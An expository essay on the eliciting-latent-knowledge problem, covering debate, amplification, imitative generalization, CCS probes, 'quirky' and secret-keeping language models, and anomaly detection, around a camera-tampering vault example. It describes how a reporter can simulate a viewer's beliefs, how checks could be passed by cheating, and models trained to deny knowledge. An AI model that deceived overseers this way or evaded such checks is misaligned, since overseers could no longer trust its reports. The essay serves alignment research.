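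Khan et al. also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. This is a good reason not to rely on one persuasive system, but it doesn't show that debate would beat the alternatives people have. A judge who always believes the consultant will be right only half the time if the consultant is assigned the wrong side half the time, but would be right 75% of the time with a real model that answers 75% of questions correctly.

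In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people in this more realistic situation. They recruited 192 participants online and gave them difficult questions with two possible answers. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, was right on 75% of these questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always correct. They estimated how likely each answer was to be right, talked to the model, and then estimated again. Half of them first had to read the model's arguments for both answers.

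Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, although it improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong. Suppose the model gets 25 of 100 questions wrong. If people correct five of those errors after reading the arguments but also abandon five of the 75 correct answers, accuracy stays the same. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does, and missing a single theft may be worse than raising several false alarms.

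In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave participants long answers from the same model and let them check the claims online. Half also got the model's guidance on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong.

They also reanalyzed data from a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. On factual questions, those who talked to the model for more than one turn were significantly less likely to be right. Part of the earlier success may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise believing the model. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn nearly everything their users know.

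These studies are more a warning about human judges than a test of debate, because no second system tried to win. They also provide little evidence about concealed knowledge. When GPT-4 answered a question wrongly, it may not have known the answer, in which case there was nothing to elicit. Experiments that assign the consultant a wrong answer to defend are closer to ELK, because the consultant may well know the right one. But a model trained to be truthful may argue badly for a falsehood, which would make lies look easier to refute than they would be coming from a system that had learned to win with them.

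*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tries to separate the content of an argument from its presentation. A language model writes each speech from a plan that fixes the evidence, the claims and the degree of certainty, while a separate style plan controls how the speech connects the facts to its conclusion. If changing only the style changes the verdict, a debater can win without better evidence.

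Zhang and colleagues point out that formal work on debate treats human judgments as the definition of a correct answer, so the judge can't be wrong. Real judges make mistakes, and a judge who is right about each of ten independent steps 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

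Mistakes that judges share won't cancel out over many debates, as random ones may. Irving has written that systematic human bias can undermine the safety argument for debate before the question of how to train the debaters comes up. His example is using AI systems for safety research, where the judges would like to believe that a new safety scheme works.

### Facts the judge cannot follow

A judge can sometimes decide a debate without understanding its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. If the debaters narrow the dispute to one inference, she may see that the conclusion follows from the premises without knowing what the terms mean. This works when the reasoning follows rules she can check mechanically. It is much less clear what to do when both debaters rely on a concept neither can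 define for her, or on a way of weighing evidence she has no reason to trust.

The best outcome would then be for the debaters to say they can't settle the question. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater for admitting this only if it successfully defends the admission, because otherwise debaters could safely answer "nobody can know" to every question. We would notice if debaters admitted this too often, but we might miss a case where a debater should have admitted it and its opponent couldn't convince the judge of that.

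The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a stricter aim for human-moderated debates: every answer we rely on should ultimately rest on a case where a person fully understood why it was correct. This is a sensible condition for trusting a debate, but it excludes whatever the models know and can't explain.

ELK researchers have disagreed about whether that exclusion matters. In a note on the LessWrong page *Giving Newcomb's Problem to Infosec Nerds*, the alignment researcher Ray imagined adding two "barristers" to the SmartVault, one arguing that the human should approve a plan and the other arguing against it. He thought this would elicit compact knowledge but not obfuscated knowledge. In the discussion that followed, one side suggested that compact knowledge might be all ELK needs, because the theft of a diamond is a simple fact and a person who learned of it would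 immediately change her mind about the plan.

The reply was that even a simple fact may be hard to argue for. The predictor's model of the world may work "just because", with no explanation a person could follow. To convince a judge that the diamond is gone, a debater would have to show that this model describes reality well and that it implies a theft. Claims like the first are hard to establish through debate.

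The other side then asked whether it would be enough to show the human any short piece of information that led her to the right verdict, even if it had nothing to do with the theft. The reply was no, because in ELK the human chooses the question and the model has to report what it represents instead of making something up. She can ask whether the diamond is on the pedestal and understand the answer "no". Debate also has to give her a checkable reason to believe that answer, whereas ELK tries to make it trustworthy through how the reporter was trained.

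## Why might perfect debate and amplification still leave ELK unsolved?

Christiano and colleagues set aside the ways debate or amplification could go wrong, such as obfuscated arguments, biased judges and badly chosen subquestions. They assume that these methods produce AI assistants that investigate the world as well as their abilities, time and computing resources allow, and honestly describe what they find. Christiano had already spent some time looking for obstacles to both methods, and he thought the most severe ones came up even in this optimistic case.

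### Better labels, one step at a time

A person who watches the SmartVault's video can label only the scenes she understands, and a reporter that simulates her fits all those labels. One way to get correct labels for harder scenes is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the viewer, and then say what he did. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. An equally intelligent viewer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. Training on the operator's label would penalize a reporter that gives the viewer's answer, but not the direct translator.

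But a reporter can also simulate a more thorough viewer, one who checks for all 100 weaknesses and so finds number 9. Christiano and colleagues argue that such a reporter would miss the operator's trick only when the predictor missed it too, in which case the direct translator would also be wrong. The labels then no longer give the translator an advantage. The two reporters would answer differently only if a plan used an idea that no person has, such as a way of corrupting the camera's memory using physics nobody understands.

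Debate and amplification are supposed to help because honest assistants could discover the physics, explain it to the operator, and help him build a plan around it. He could then label the scene correctly, while a reporter limited to what people knew before would get it wrong. Christiano and colleagues call this "doing science", which includes everything people do to improve their understanding of the world, from running experiments to reading books.

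In the example of 1,000 scenes, this is how training rejects the simulator of an unaided human. But training still can't reject the simulator of an aided human, which makes its best guess from everything people and their assistants have learned. That reporter is wrong only on the last 100 scenes, where the assistants can't find the theft either.

### Why the assistants might not keep up

Even perfect debate and amplification might not teach people everything the predictor knows, because people and the predictor learn differently. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. People change their beliefs by considering arguments and making observations. Christiano and colleagues see no reason why the two processes should acquire the same knowledge with the same effort, and either could take less effort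 for a given piece of knowledge. It is plausible, then, that assistants able to teach people everything the predictor knows would take much more computation to train than the predictor itself.

They illustrate this with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes that proteins fold into. A model that can break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does could easily cost far more to train than a more powerful successor to AlphaFold. The best way to understand biology might one day be to train large networks to make predictions, and people might know nothing about these networks except that their predictions come true.

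Suppose a theft depends on a regularity that the predictor learned from a huge amount of footage. The assistants would have found it too with enough computation, but ELK allows only slightly more than the predictor's own training used. A simulator of a human with the best help this limit allows fits every label, and neither people nor assistants can see anything wrong with it. It fails when the SmartVault finds a plan that uses the regularity the assistants missed.

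The protein example requires more than ELK does, because an explanation of folding has to say why the protein takes its shape, while the vault's owner only wants to know whether the diamond is there. An aided person might label a scene correctly from a partial understanding, for instance by noticing that a supposedly harmless action always comes just before strange camera behaviour. So people may need to learn much less than the predictor knows. This makes the problem easier but probably doesn't solve it, because the SmartVault searches for plans that rate well, and any kind of theft that leaves no such clue will rate well.

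### Why not pay for more computation?

A 2022 forum post, *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, objects that this complaint is surprisingly mild, because it shows only that both methods might need a lot of computation, not that they have a fatal flaw. (IDA, iterated distillation and amplification, is another name for training by amplification.) The vault is also an odd setting for a worry about competitiveness, since nobody loses a diamond because someone else bought a cheaper vault. The post imagines a diamond owner who refuses to pay five times as much for a vault based on debate. He later admits at a yacht party that his diamond is gone and that his SmartVault had been holding a photo of the room in front of the camera, and his friends remind him of his refusal.

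The author accepts that cost could matter a great deal if AI developers are racing each other, and guesses that this is the real reason for the requirement. That is a fair reading, because Christiano and colleagues worry that somebody will deploy the cheaper system whatever others do. But the size of the difference in cost matters. Many buyers would pay five times as much for a vault that works, and a law could make everyone pay it. Christiano and colleagues don't give a figure for the difference, and nothing in their argument limits it. If the cost of teaching people grows faster than the cost of training predictors, a fivefold difference for one model could become a 500-fold difference for a later one.

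It would also be hard to know how much computation the assistants need. Suppose the owner gives them more, and they find 60 of the last 100 thefts. The labels now cover 960 scenes, and the old simulator of an aided human gets 60 of them wrong. But a simulator of the better-aided human fits all 960 and misses the remaining 40 thefts. Nobody can tell from those 40 scenes that the assistants need still more computation, because the scenes look just like ones in which the diamond is safe. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* says that a well-designed system would require enough computation for a robust reporter, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know when that amount had been reached.

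The post's other suggestion is to use debate to choose the vault's actions as well as to train the reporter. AI systems would argue about each plan, and a human judge would decide based on their arguments. This could well be safer, since each plan would need a justification that a person can follow. However, it rules out plans that nobody can follow, and ARC is concerned with a world where such plans have large advantages.

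### Could people learn whatever gradient descent learns?

Christiano and colleagues say the builder could undermine their counterexample by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. To meet the competitiveness requirement, people would have to learn it using similar resources. This would be a valid move in the game between builder and breaker, but it isn't clear how the builder would make the argument. He could ask whether people might learn some feature of the world by a particular method, and the breaker could say no every time without contradicting himself.

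This reply would work if the overseer were universal in the sense Christiano tried to define in 2019. But he doubted that his practical suggestions would produce such an overseer, so anyone making the reply would still have to show that theirs is universal.

The reply may work better for some kinds of knowledge than for others. If the predictor discovered a deeper theory of physics, Christiano and colleagues think people might well learn it more efficiently than gradient descent, by working out how the theory accounts for the objects they already know. But they don't expect many cases to be this tidy. They worry more about knowledge that consists of a great many correlations, with no structure that a person would recognize as a concept. It is hard to see what the assistants would teach in that case.

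This argument depends heavily on the worst-case standard. The counterexample needs only a plausible world in which gradient descent is much more efficient than science. The protein illustration is an appeal to intuition about whether such a world is plausible, not evidence that the gap is large for any existing system. Someone who would settle for a method that works on real systems could try to measure the gap by varying the resources put into assistants and checking how much of a predictor's knowledge people pick up. But researchers can only do this with facts they can check in some other way, and the worry is about facts that nobody can check.

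### Using gradient descent to improve people's beliefs

Gradient descent is good at acquiring knowledge, so people might be able to use it to improve their own. Imitative generalization applies this idea by searching for the change to people's beliefs that would let them predict the data best. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a post based on work with Christiano at OpenAI, explains the method using photos of dogs as an example.

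Suppose every husky in the labelled photos is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photos are on grass. A network might learn that a lot of white pixels in the bottom half of a photo means "husky", because this fits the labelled photos as well as any description of the dog. A person would find that rule absurd. The scheme therefore looks for written instructions, z, that a person could use to label photos:

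1. People judge how plausible various instructions are, and a model learns to predict their judgments.
2. People judge how likely a label is for a photo, assuming that certain instructions are right. A model learns to predict these judgments too.
3. A search finds the instructions with the highest score.
4. People use the winning instructions to label some of the new photos, and a model learns to label the rest as they would.

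The score in the third step is

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

where P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions, and the sum adds up how well the instructions predict the label yᵢ of each photo xᵢ. If people find "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" 10,000 times as plausible as the rule about white pixels, and both fit the labelled photos equally well, the sums are the same and the description wins. People who follow it will recognize a husky on grass.

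In the vault example, the data would be footage and z would be a change in how people understand the world. If the predictor does well because it has learned some unknown physics, the search should find that physics, because people who believed in it would predict the footage better. They could then use it to operate the vault and label thefts that depend on it, and a simulator of people who had only done ordinary science would get those labels wrong. In theory, this answers the protein-folding argument, because the search gets as much computation as the predictor's training and doesn't have to go through the steps of ordinary science.

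Finding a suitable form for z is hard. Written instructions containing everything a vision model knows about images would be extremely long, though amplification or debate might help people use them. It is even less clear how words could teach someone to predict protein folding. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* suggests that z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. Even a blind person could then label photos by checking whether the parts that detect floppy ears or fluffy coats were active.

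But the notes would have to be true. Someone could label the snow detector "husky detector" and fit the labelled photos just as well. The scheme relies on people noticing that something is wrong, for example because the supposed husky detector responds without any input from the parts that detect ears, tails and coats. The post describes imitative generalization as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Christiano and colleagues consider it even more speculative than debate and amplification, but again assume for the sake of argument that it works.

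### A better model with no diamond in it

The counterexample here is ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or model uses to represent the world. In the vault example, people would like a change to their understanding that teaches them about transistors and leaves their ideas of "diamond" and "robber" alone. But the best change for predicting footage may remove those ideas. People who adopted it could predict the video very well and still not be able to say whether the diamond was on the pedestal. It would be worse if the word "diamond" remained in the new model with a different meaning and nobody noticed.

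The score penalizes a change only once for seeming implausible to people, but it counts the fit to the data again with every example. Suppose people find a strange model a million times less plausible than a familiar one, but it gives each actual outcome a probability 1% higher (50.5% instead of 50%, for example). Since 1.01 to the power of 1,400 is a little over a million, the strange model scores higher after about 1,400 examples, and a powerful predictor would learn from far more than that.

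A model could represent the world in more detail than people do, for instance as atoms where people see solid objects, or it could represent the world more abstractly. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles of sociology without referring to what individual people believe or want. They are most concerned about mismatches too messy to fit either description. In 2021 they thought that language models might use mostly human concepts, but might also do at least some of their thinking in quite alien ways that had no short explanation.

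Even then, the problem may be solvable. Finding such a model through science may take too many resources, but once people have it, they can study how it works. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code for their simulation of our universe, the computing power to run it and a program that turns the results into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the simulation's rules. By watching it run, people might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they found it.

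Christiano and colleagues want to describe how people would recognize the right match for any model, even if there would never be time to carry out the procedure. They don't think it's enough that the match "might be obvious". Without such a description, people and their assistants have a model that predicts very well and some labelled scenes, but no good way to choose between reporters that fit the labels. This is the original ELK problem, except that the human simulator now imitates people who know much more. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better labels aren't enough, and that training must also have some built-in preference for the direct translator.

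### Two reasons for optimism

Christiano and colleagues had spoken to nobody who was willing to live with ELK unsolved if it became a real problem. Living with it could mean letting AI systems build a complicated factory in Tanzania without being able to find out whether it makes drones designed to kill everyone. People who are optimistic about alignment tend instead to hope either that ELK will prove easy in practice or that weaker systems overseen through debate and similar techniques will help to solve it. Christiano and colleagues don't name anyone who holds either hope.

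Those who hope that ELK will be easy may expect honest answers to carry over from easy questions to hard ones, without ontology mismatch becoming a problem. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that aim for this easy-to-hard generalization, along with unsupervised methods, which don't rely on human labels. They built datasets around three challenges that such methods could realistically face. Ensembles and combinations of the two approaches sometimes did better than the existing methods, but no technique reliably did well on all three challenges.

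Datasets designed to make methods fail can't show how often those methods would fail in ordinary use, and the methods may improve. But anyone relying on such a method has to trust it on questions whose answers they can't check, which is harder when it fails on questions they can check.

The plan to rely on weaker systems needs debate or similar techniques to keep those systems' work understandable to people, perhaps with interpretability to reduce the risk of deception. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* is sympathetic to these methods. Its author became more optimistic about debate and amplification after finding that the main published objection to them was cost.

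Some recent evidence also favours debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate outperformed consultancy in tests with code, logic and mathematics, but only when the judge was capable enough. In one pairing where it was, Claude Opus 4.6 debated and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, judged. This is encouraging for a plan that needs debate to work only for a while, although two successive models are much closer in ability than a person and a superintelligent system would be. People might remain capable enough to judge for a long time if the ability required stays the same, but they would eventually fall short if it rises as debaters improve.

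The plan also depends on timing. The systems have to be weak enough for people to oversee but good enough at alignment research to solve what people haven't. A weak predictor might not know of any thefts that a person with AI help would miss, but the solution has to be found before its successors arrive, which could be soon. Christiano and colleagues also expect that AI systems may be much better at some tasks than at others, so even a very capable system might need close supervision in alignment research. They see this as a reason to do more of that research in advance, which would show whether it is feasible and make it easier for people to delegate the rest.

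## Can interpretability read a model's knowledge directly?

If better labels can't rule out a reporter that simulates an aided human, researchers could try to read the answer from the predictor's internals instead of training a reporter on labels.

In the easiest case, a single neuron is active whenever the predictor represents a diamond on the pedestal. Researchers could find it by checking the neurons by hand. Or they could train a reporter with a penalty for reading more than a few neurons, and it would probably use the same one. They might still pick a neuron for "a person would think there is a diamond" by mistake, but Christiano and colleagues think that neuron's connections to other neurons might reveal the error.

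Interpretation is hard when "diamond" corresponds to a complicated function of the predictor's internals, perhaps one that takes longer to write down than the predictor itself. A function that complicated can compute the concept itself instead of finding it in the predictor. Suppose researchers allow a function with a billion parameters between the predictor's activations and the word "diamond". The function could pick out the predicted pixels, ignore everything else, and do its own image recognition. It would be right on every easy scene, so the researchers might conclude that they had found the predictor's concept of a diamond when they had actually built a human simulator.

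So researchers need a way to choose between interpretations that fit equally well. Christiano and colleagues expect them to check whether their interpretations of different parts of the network agree, and to judge in which interpretation the concept is less likely to be made up. Someone who trains a reporter needs the same things, as consistency checks and regularizers. Anyone who could define them fully would have a plausible solution to ELK, which they could use to train a reporter or to automate interpretability. This is why Christiano and colleagues consider the two approaches so closely related. They see a bigger difference in method. Interpretability researchers mostly study how existing networks store knowledge and try to keep up as models improve, while ARC looks for a solution that works even in the worst case.

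### Simple answers, fast answers and early answers

Christiano and colleagues show how the complexity penalty fails using an example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to three fixed rules. They imagine people in that world who see only how many cells are on in each large block and explain the counts by objects such as a "glider", a pattern of five cells that moves diagonally. The predictor tracks every cell. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so an object with ten times as many cells takes ten times as much space to store. A human simulator only has to store how the objects behave, and that description grows more slowly with the size of the objects. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is simpler than the translator. Training a separate reporter for one narrow kind of question delays this but doesn't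 prevent it.

A penalty on computation time is more promising. The human simulator has to compute what a person would infer, while the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, and this saving may grow with the predictor. But the penalty helps only if simulating a person on the training scenes takes a lot of computation. If it doesn't, the simulator's computation time stays fixed, while the translator may have to use more and more variables as predictors grow. Adding very hard puzzles, such as an encrypted message, may not help either, because both reporters could fail to solve them. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some well-chosen set of scenes would make the translator faster than the simulator.

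Another option is to use the order in which the predictor computes things. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen tears after he leaves. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator also needs the predictor to have computed the tear, because the tear affects what a viewer will believe. Training could therefore penalize a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads.

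A more careful robber defeats this rule. He rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear that viewers will think the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will steal it. A reporter can save time by answering "still there" as soon as it can tell either that the diamond will be safe or that a person will think so. Training may favour this shortcut if it ever helps.

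Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing a reporter during training if it works with many different predictors. A translator depends on how its own predictor uses each variable. It might find the diamond by comparing variable 38 with variable 187, and it would produce gibberish with a predictor that used those variables for something else. A human simulator only needs to find the video, so it would work with many predictors and could be penalized. However, a simulator could avoid the penalty by memorizing what its own predictor looks like and answering nonsense for any other. This takes a lot of memory if the predictor is complicated, but very little if the predictor applies a few physical laws to an enormous number of atoms.

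### Comparing answers across scenes

People can also look for patterns in a reporter's answers about many scenes. If it reports tampering in one scene but not in a nearly identical scene where the tampering is harder to see, it may be reporting only what people can detect.

In one subtler example, the SmartVault repeatedly accesses a location in memory, which looks harmless but can corrupt the camera. In 1,000 such runs, the predictor would forecast that the SmartVault tampers with the camera in 490 and stops the robber in 10, so the diamond appears safe in about 500. People notice the memory access but don't know what it does, and they consider tampering and a successful defence equally rare.

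For each of the 500 videos, the human simulator therefore gives about even odds to tampering and a real defence. Over all 1,000 runs, it puts the chance of each at 25%, but the chance of both together at less than 1%, compared with about 6% if the two were unrelated. The direct translator's answers, 49% and 1%, show no such negative correlation. People could penalize the correlation without understanding what the memory access does.

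A bad reporter might learn to pass this test too. It could start from a person's conclusions, search for answers that would look suspiciously linked, and adjust them. To know which way to adjust them, it has to find out where people's expectations are wrong. That could mean running the predictor on many scenes, which might take more computation than answering honestly. But if the predictor is a trillion times the size of a person's model of the world, a rough model only twice the size of the person's might reveal the same errors with very little computation.

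Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive, and some consistency check may yet give the translator a large advantage. But they suspect there is always some way to cheat, because people usually can't choose between consistent stories by consistency alone and also favor simple explanations that have worked before.

### Looking for beliefs that obey logic

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tested a much simpler consistency check on real language models. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a model's knowledge without using labels or the model's own answers. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write one version followed by "Yes" and another followed by "No", so one is true and the other false. They record the model's activations for both. They then subtract the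 average activations for all the "Yes" versions from those for each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", to reduce the effect of the last word.

They then train a probe, which here is a weighted sum of the activations converted into a number between 0 and 1. If p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's outputs for the two versions, the loss for each question is

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}².

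The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy that, so the second term penalizes outputs near 0.5. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and outputs of 1 and 0 give zero.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS's loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice was more accurate.

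The more interesting test for ELK started each prompt with several wrongly answered questions to mislead the models. Most models weren't affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS remained accurate on UnifiedQA's activations, going from 82.1% to 83.8%. In this case, at least, the model still represented correct answers that it had stopped giving.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

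The case for CCS depends on the claim that few features of a model other than truth have this kind of consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes–no property of the questions can have it. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version if the question has an even number of words, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two outputs add up to one and are never intermediate values, so the loss is zero, as low as for a perfect truth detector.

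The theorem doesn't show that a simple probe could compute such a property, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment on movie reviews, where the probe should learn whether a review is positive. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many of its probes identified the added word perfectly. Two standard methods for finding the main pattern in data, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, also detected the added word.

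Real datasets rarely contain random words like "banana", so the next experiment added an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everybody copies, and said whether she thought the review was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt didn't give Alice's opinion of the text being classified, but earlier examples showed that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer for companies, though they differed from the others only in their random starting values. The two standard methods mostly classified companies correctly.

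The wording of the prompt mattered even without such tricks. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the methods were more accurate with one model when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally. That instruction shouldn't matter if the methods were detecting what the model knows. CCS and principal component analysis also agreed more often than their accuracies would predict, even though principal component analysis doesn't use logical consistency. This suggests that both mostly find whatever distinction is most prominent in the activations, which is sometimes the one between true and false.

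It is less clear that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe in the second experiment could get the same results by checking whether the final "positive" or "negative" matched the word in Alice's opinion. Their argument about future methods therefore relies more on theory than on this experiment. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent, so adding more consistency requirements might rule out the "banana" feature but not other people's opinions. Burns suggested in 2022 that there would be few features representing beliefs, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many.

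This is much the same problem as in the vault. A viewer who is 95% sure that the diamond is there is 5% sure that it is gone, so her beliefs satisfy the CCS loss about as well as the predictor's do. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the assumption that fails, which is that once CCS has removed the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, their wording, the next most prominent difference is knowledge. Removing more irrelevant features should make that assumption safer, but it may not remove a viewer's belief about the diamond, which is relevant to the question in a way that the word "banana" is not.

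### Models that give wrong answers to Bob

Training a probe on correct labels would keep it from tracking an irrelevant feature, such as whether the word "banana" appears in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues found that an ordinary probe trained this way worked well in all their experiments. But people can label only what they know, so the probe also has to work on questions they can't judge.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, measured how well such probes do this. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models that answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and make systematic mistakes when the name is Bob. In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would call 17 + 25 = 52 true and 17 + 25 = 42 false.

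A probe trained on Alice's questions could learn to detect either the right answer or the answer the model is about to give, since these are the same for Alice. They differ for Bob, just as the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers in the vault's hard scenes. In the most demanding test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones.

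Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random true example above a random false one. Averaged over the datasets, a probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53 on his hard questions, and one trained on correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The table shows how much of the gap between these two scores different probes closed.

| Probe | Training data | Share of gap closed |
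|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on both versions of each question | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
| Logistic regression on the question alone | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 68% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions, without labels | 54% |
| CCS | All questions, without labels | 15% |

On all of Bob's questions, including easy ones, the best method closed 89% of the gap. Almost all the information was still there, since a probe trained with correct labels on Bob's questions did nearly as well as one trained and tested on Alice's. CCS did worst in the last row, where it had both characters' questions, the setup its designers intended. We would expect this if CCS sometimes picks up Bob's answers instead of the truth.

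The choice of layer also mattered. Probes on the middle layers tended to follow the truth for both characters, but those on later layers were less predictable. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that was almost as informative as the best one. This resembles the rule of reading the predictor's early computations, before its output is determined. The careful robber example shows how that rule could fail in principle, but it helped here.

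These results are good evidence that a model can keep representing the truth while it gives false answers, and that a probe requiring little compute can often find it. Results varied a lot between datasets, with the best method closing 92% of the gap on sentiment but only 40% on science questions. The test was also easier than the SmartVault problem in several ways. Fine-tuning taught the models to give Alice correct answers, so the probes were looking for information the models had already learned to output. Addition and movie reviews involve familiar human concepts, so there was no ontology mismatch. And nobody was searching for questions that the probes would get wrong, whereas the SmartVault would search for plans that the probes rate as safe.

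Mallen and colleagues argue that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people or the model's own answers, as long as it makes different mistakes. Similarly, if Christiano and colleagues had to deploy a powerful system at short notice, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. Reporters that fail will probably say what a person would have said, so a single alarm is informative. If five reporters each missed 20% of thefts independently, all five would miss only about 0.03%. But if all five had learned to report what a viewer would believe, they would miss the same thefts, and the extra reporters wouldn't help.

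### Looking inside models that keep secrets

More recent tests use models trained to withhold information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word didn't appear in the prompt or the training data. They tried two interpretability tools. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would favour if they came from the last layer. Sparse autoencoders break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The interpretability tools were effective at recovering the word, and so were methods that used only the model's text.

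In a follow-up, interpretability tools were less effective than the best methods that don't look inside the model. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Another language model then tried to guess the secret using various tools. In every setting, the most effective tools wrote the first few words of the model's reply and let it continue, which often led it to reveal the secret.

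Reading a model's internals doesn't necessarily work better than finding a cleverer way to ask. But asking requires a model that can put its hidden knowledge into words. A vault predictor trained only to produce video may be unable to do this, and a human simulator could continue any sentence with what a viewer would believe.

*MechELK* (2026) combines several interpretability tools. It first uses sparse autoencoders and swaps activations between runs to locate features that seem to carry knowledge. It then tests whether those features influence the model, to rule out coincidental correlations, and finally adjusts the activations to bring out the hidden answer. The paper reports that the method identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive.

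The second step improves on choosing the most prominent feature, because a randomly inserted word like "banana" may have little influence on how the model answers. But it doesn't identify whose belief a feature represents. A model that predicts what people will say must use its representation of what they believe, so that representation also influences the output. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second personality within the model to report on its internal states. This is another trained reporter, so it too could fit the training data without reporting those states accurately.

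### Asking for the reason behind a prediction

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent, instead of only checking that they are. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven, and both a direct translator and a human simulator would give answers that fit this expectation. The translator's answers may fit because the predictor has strongly connected quantities for "diamond at ten minutes" and "diamond at eleven minutes". The human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a story that a person would find coherent.

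Christiano and colleagues use "reason" to mean, roughly, a way to verify that a pattern holds. The connection between the two quantities is a short reason. The longest is "just because", which means running the whole computation on many inputs and seeing the pattern appear. Training could favour reporters with short reasons, or those whose consistency comes from facts about the predictor rather than from anything the reporter does to produce it. It could also take into account how much more likely a given reason would be if the reporter had matched the two models of the world correctly than if it were a random reporter. Christiano and colleagues admitted that all this was vague and that they had no good definition of a reason.

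The Alignment Research Center later made this its main approach to ELK, and describes it as searching for the "reason" for particular correlations in a model's output. In one post, it uses the method to find gliders in the Game of Life. As a rough illustration, suppose the number of live cells in one block often drops by five as the number in the next block rises by five. The reason is usually a glider crossing from one to the other. A search for reasons could therefore lead to the glider without anyone having to describe one in terms of cells.

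One version, called mechanistic anomaly detection, doesn't require anyone to translate the predictor's concepts. Researchers would take scenes they trust and find out what makes the predictor forecast a diamond on camera. Normally, the reason is that a diamond is there. In a new scene, they would check whether the predictor forecasts the same picture for the same reason. If someone has put a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the picture may be identical, but the reason for it is different. This could work even in the 100 vault scenes where nobody can find the theft, because people only need to know that something unusual is producing the picture.

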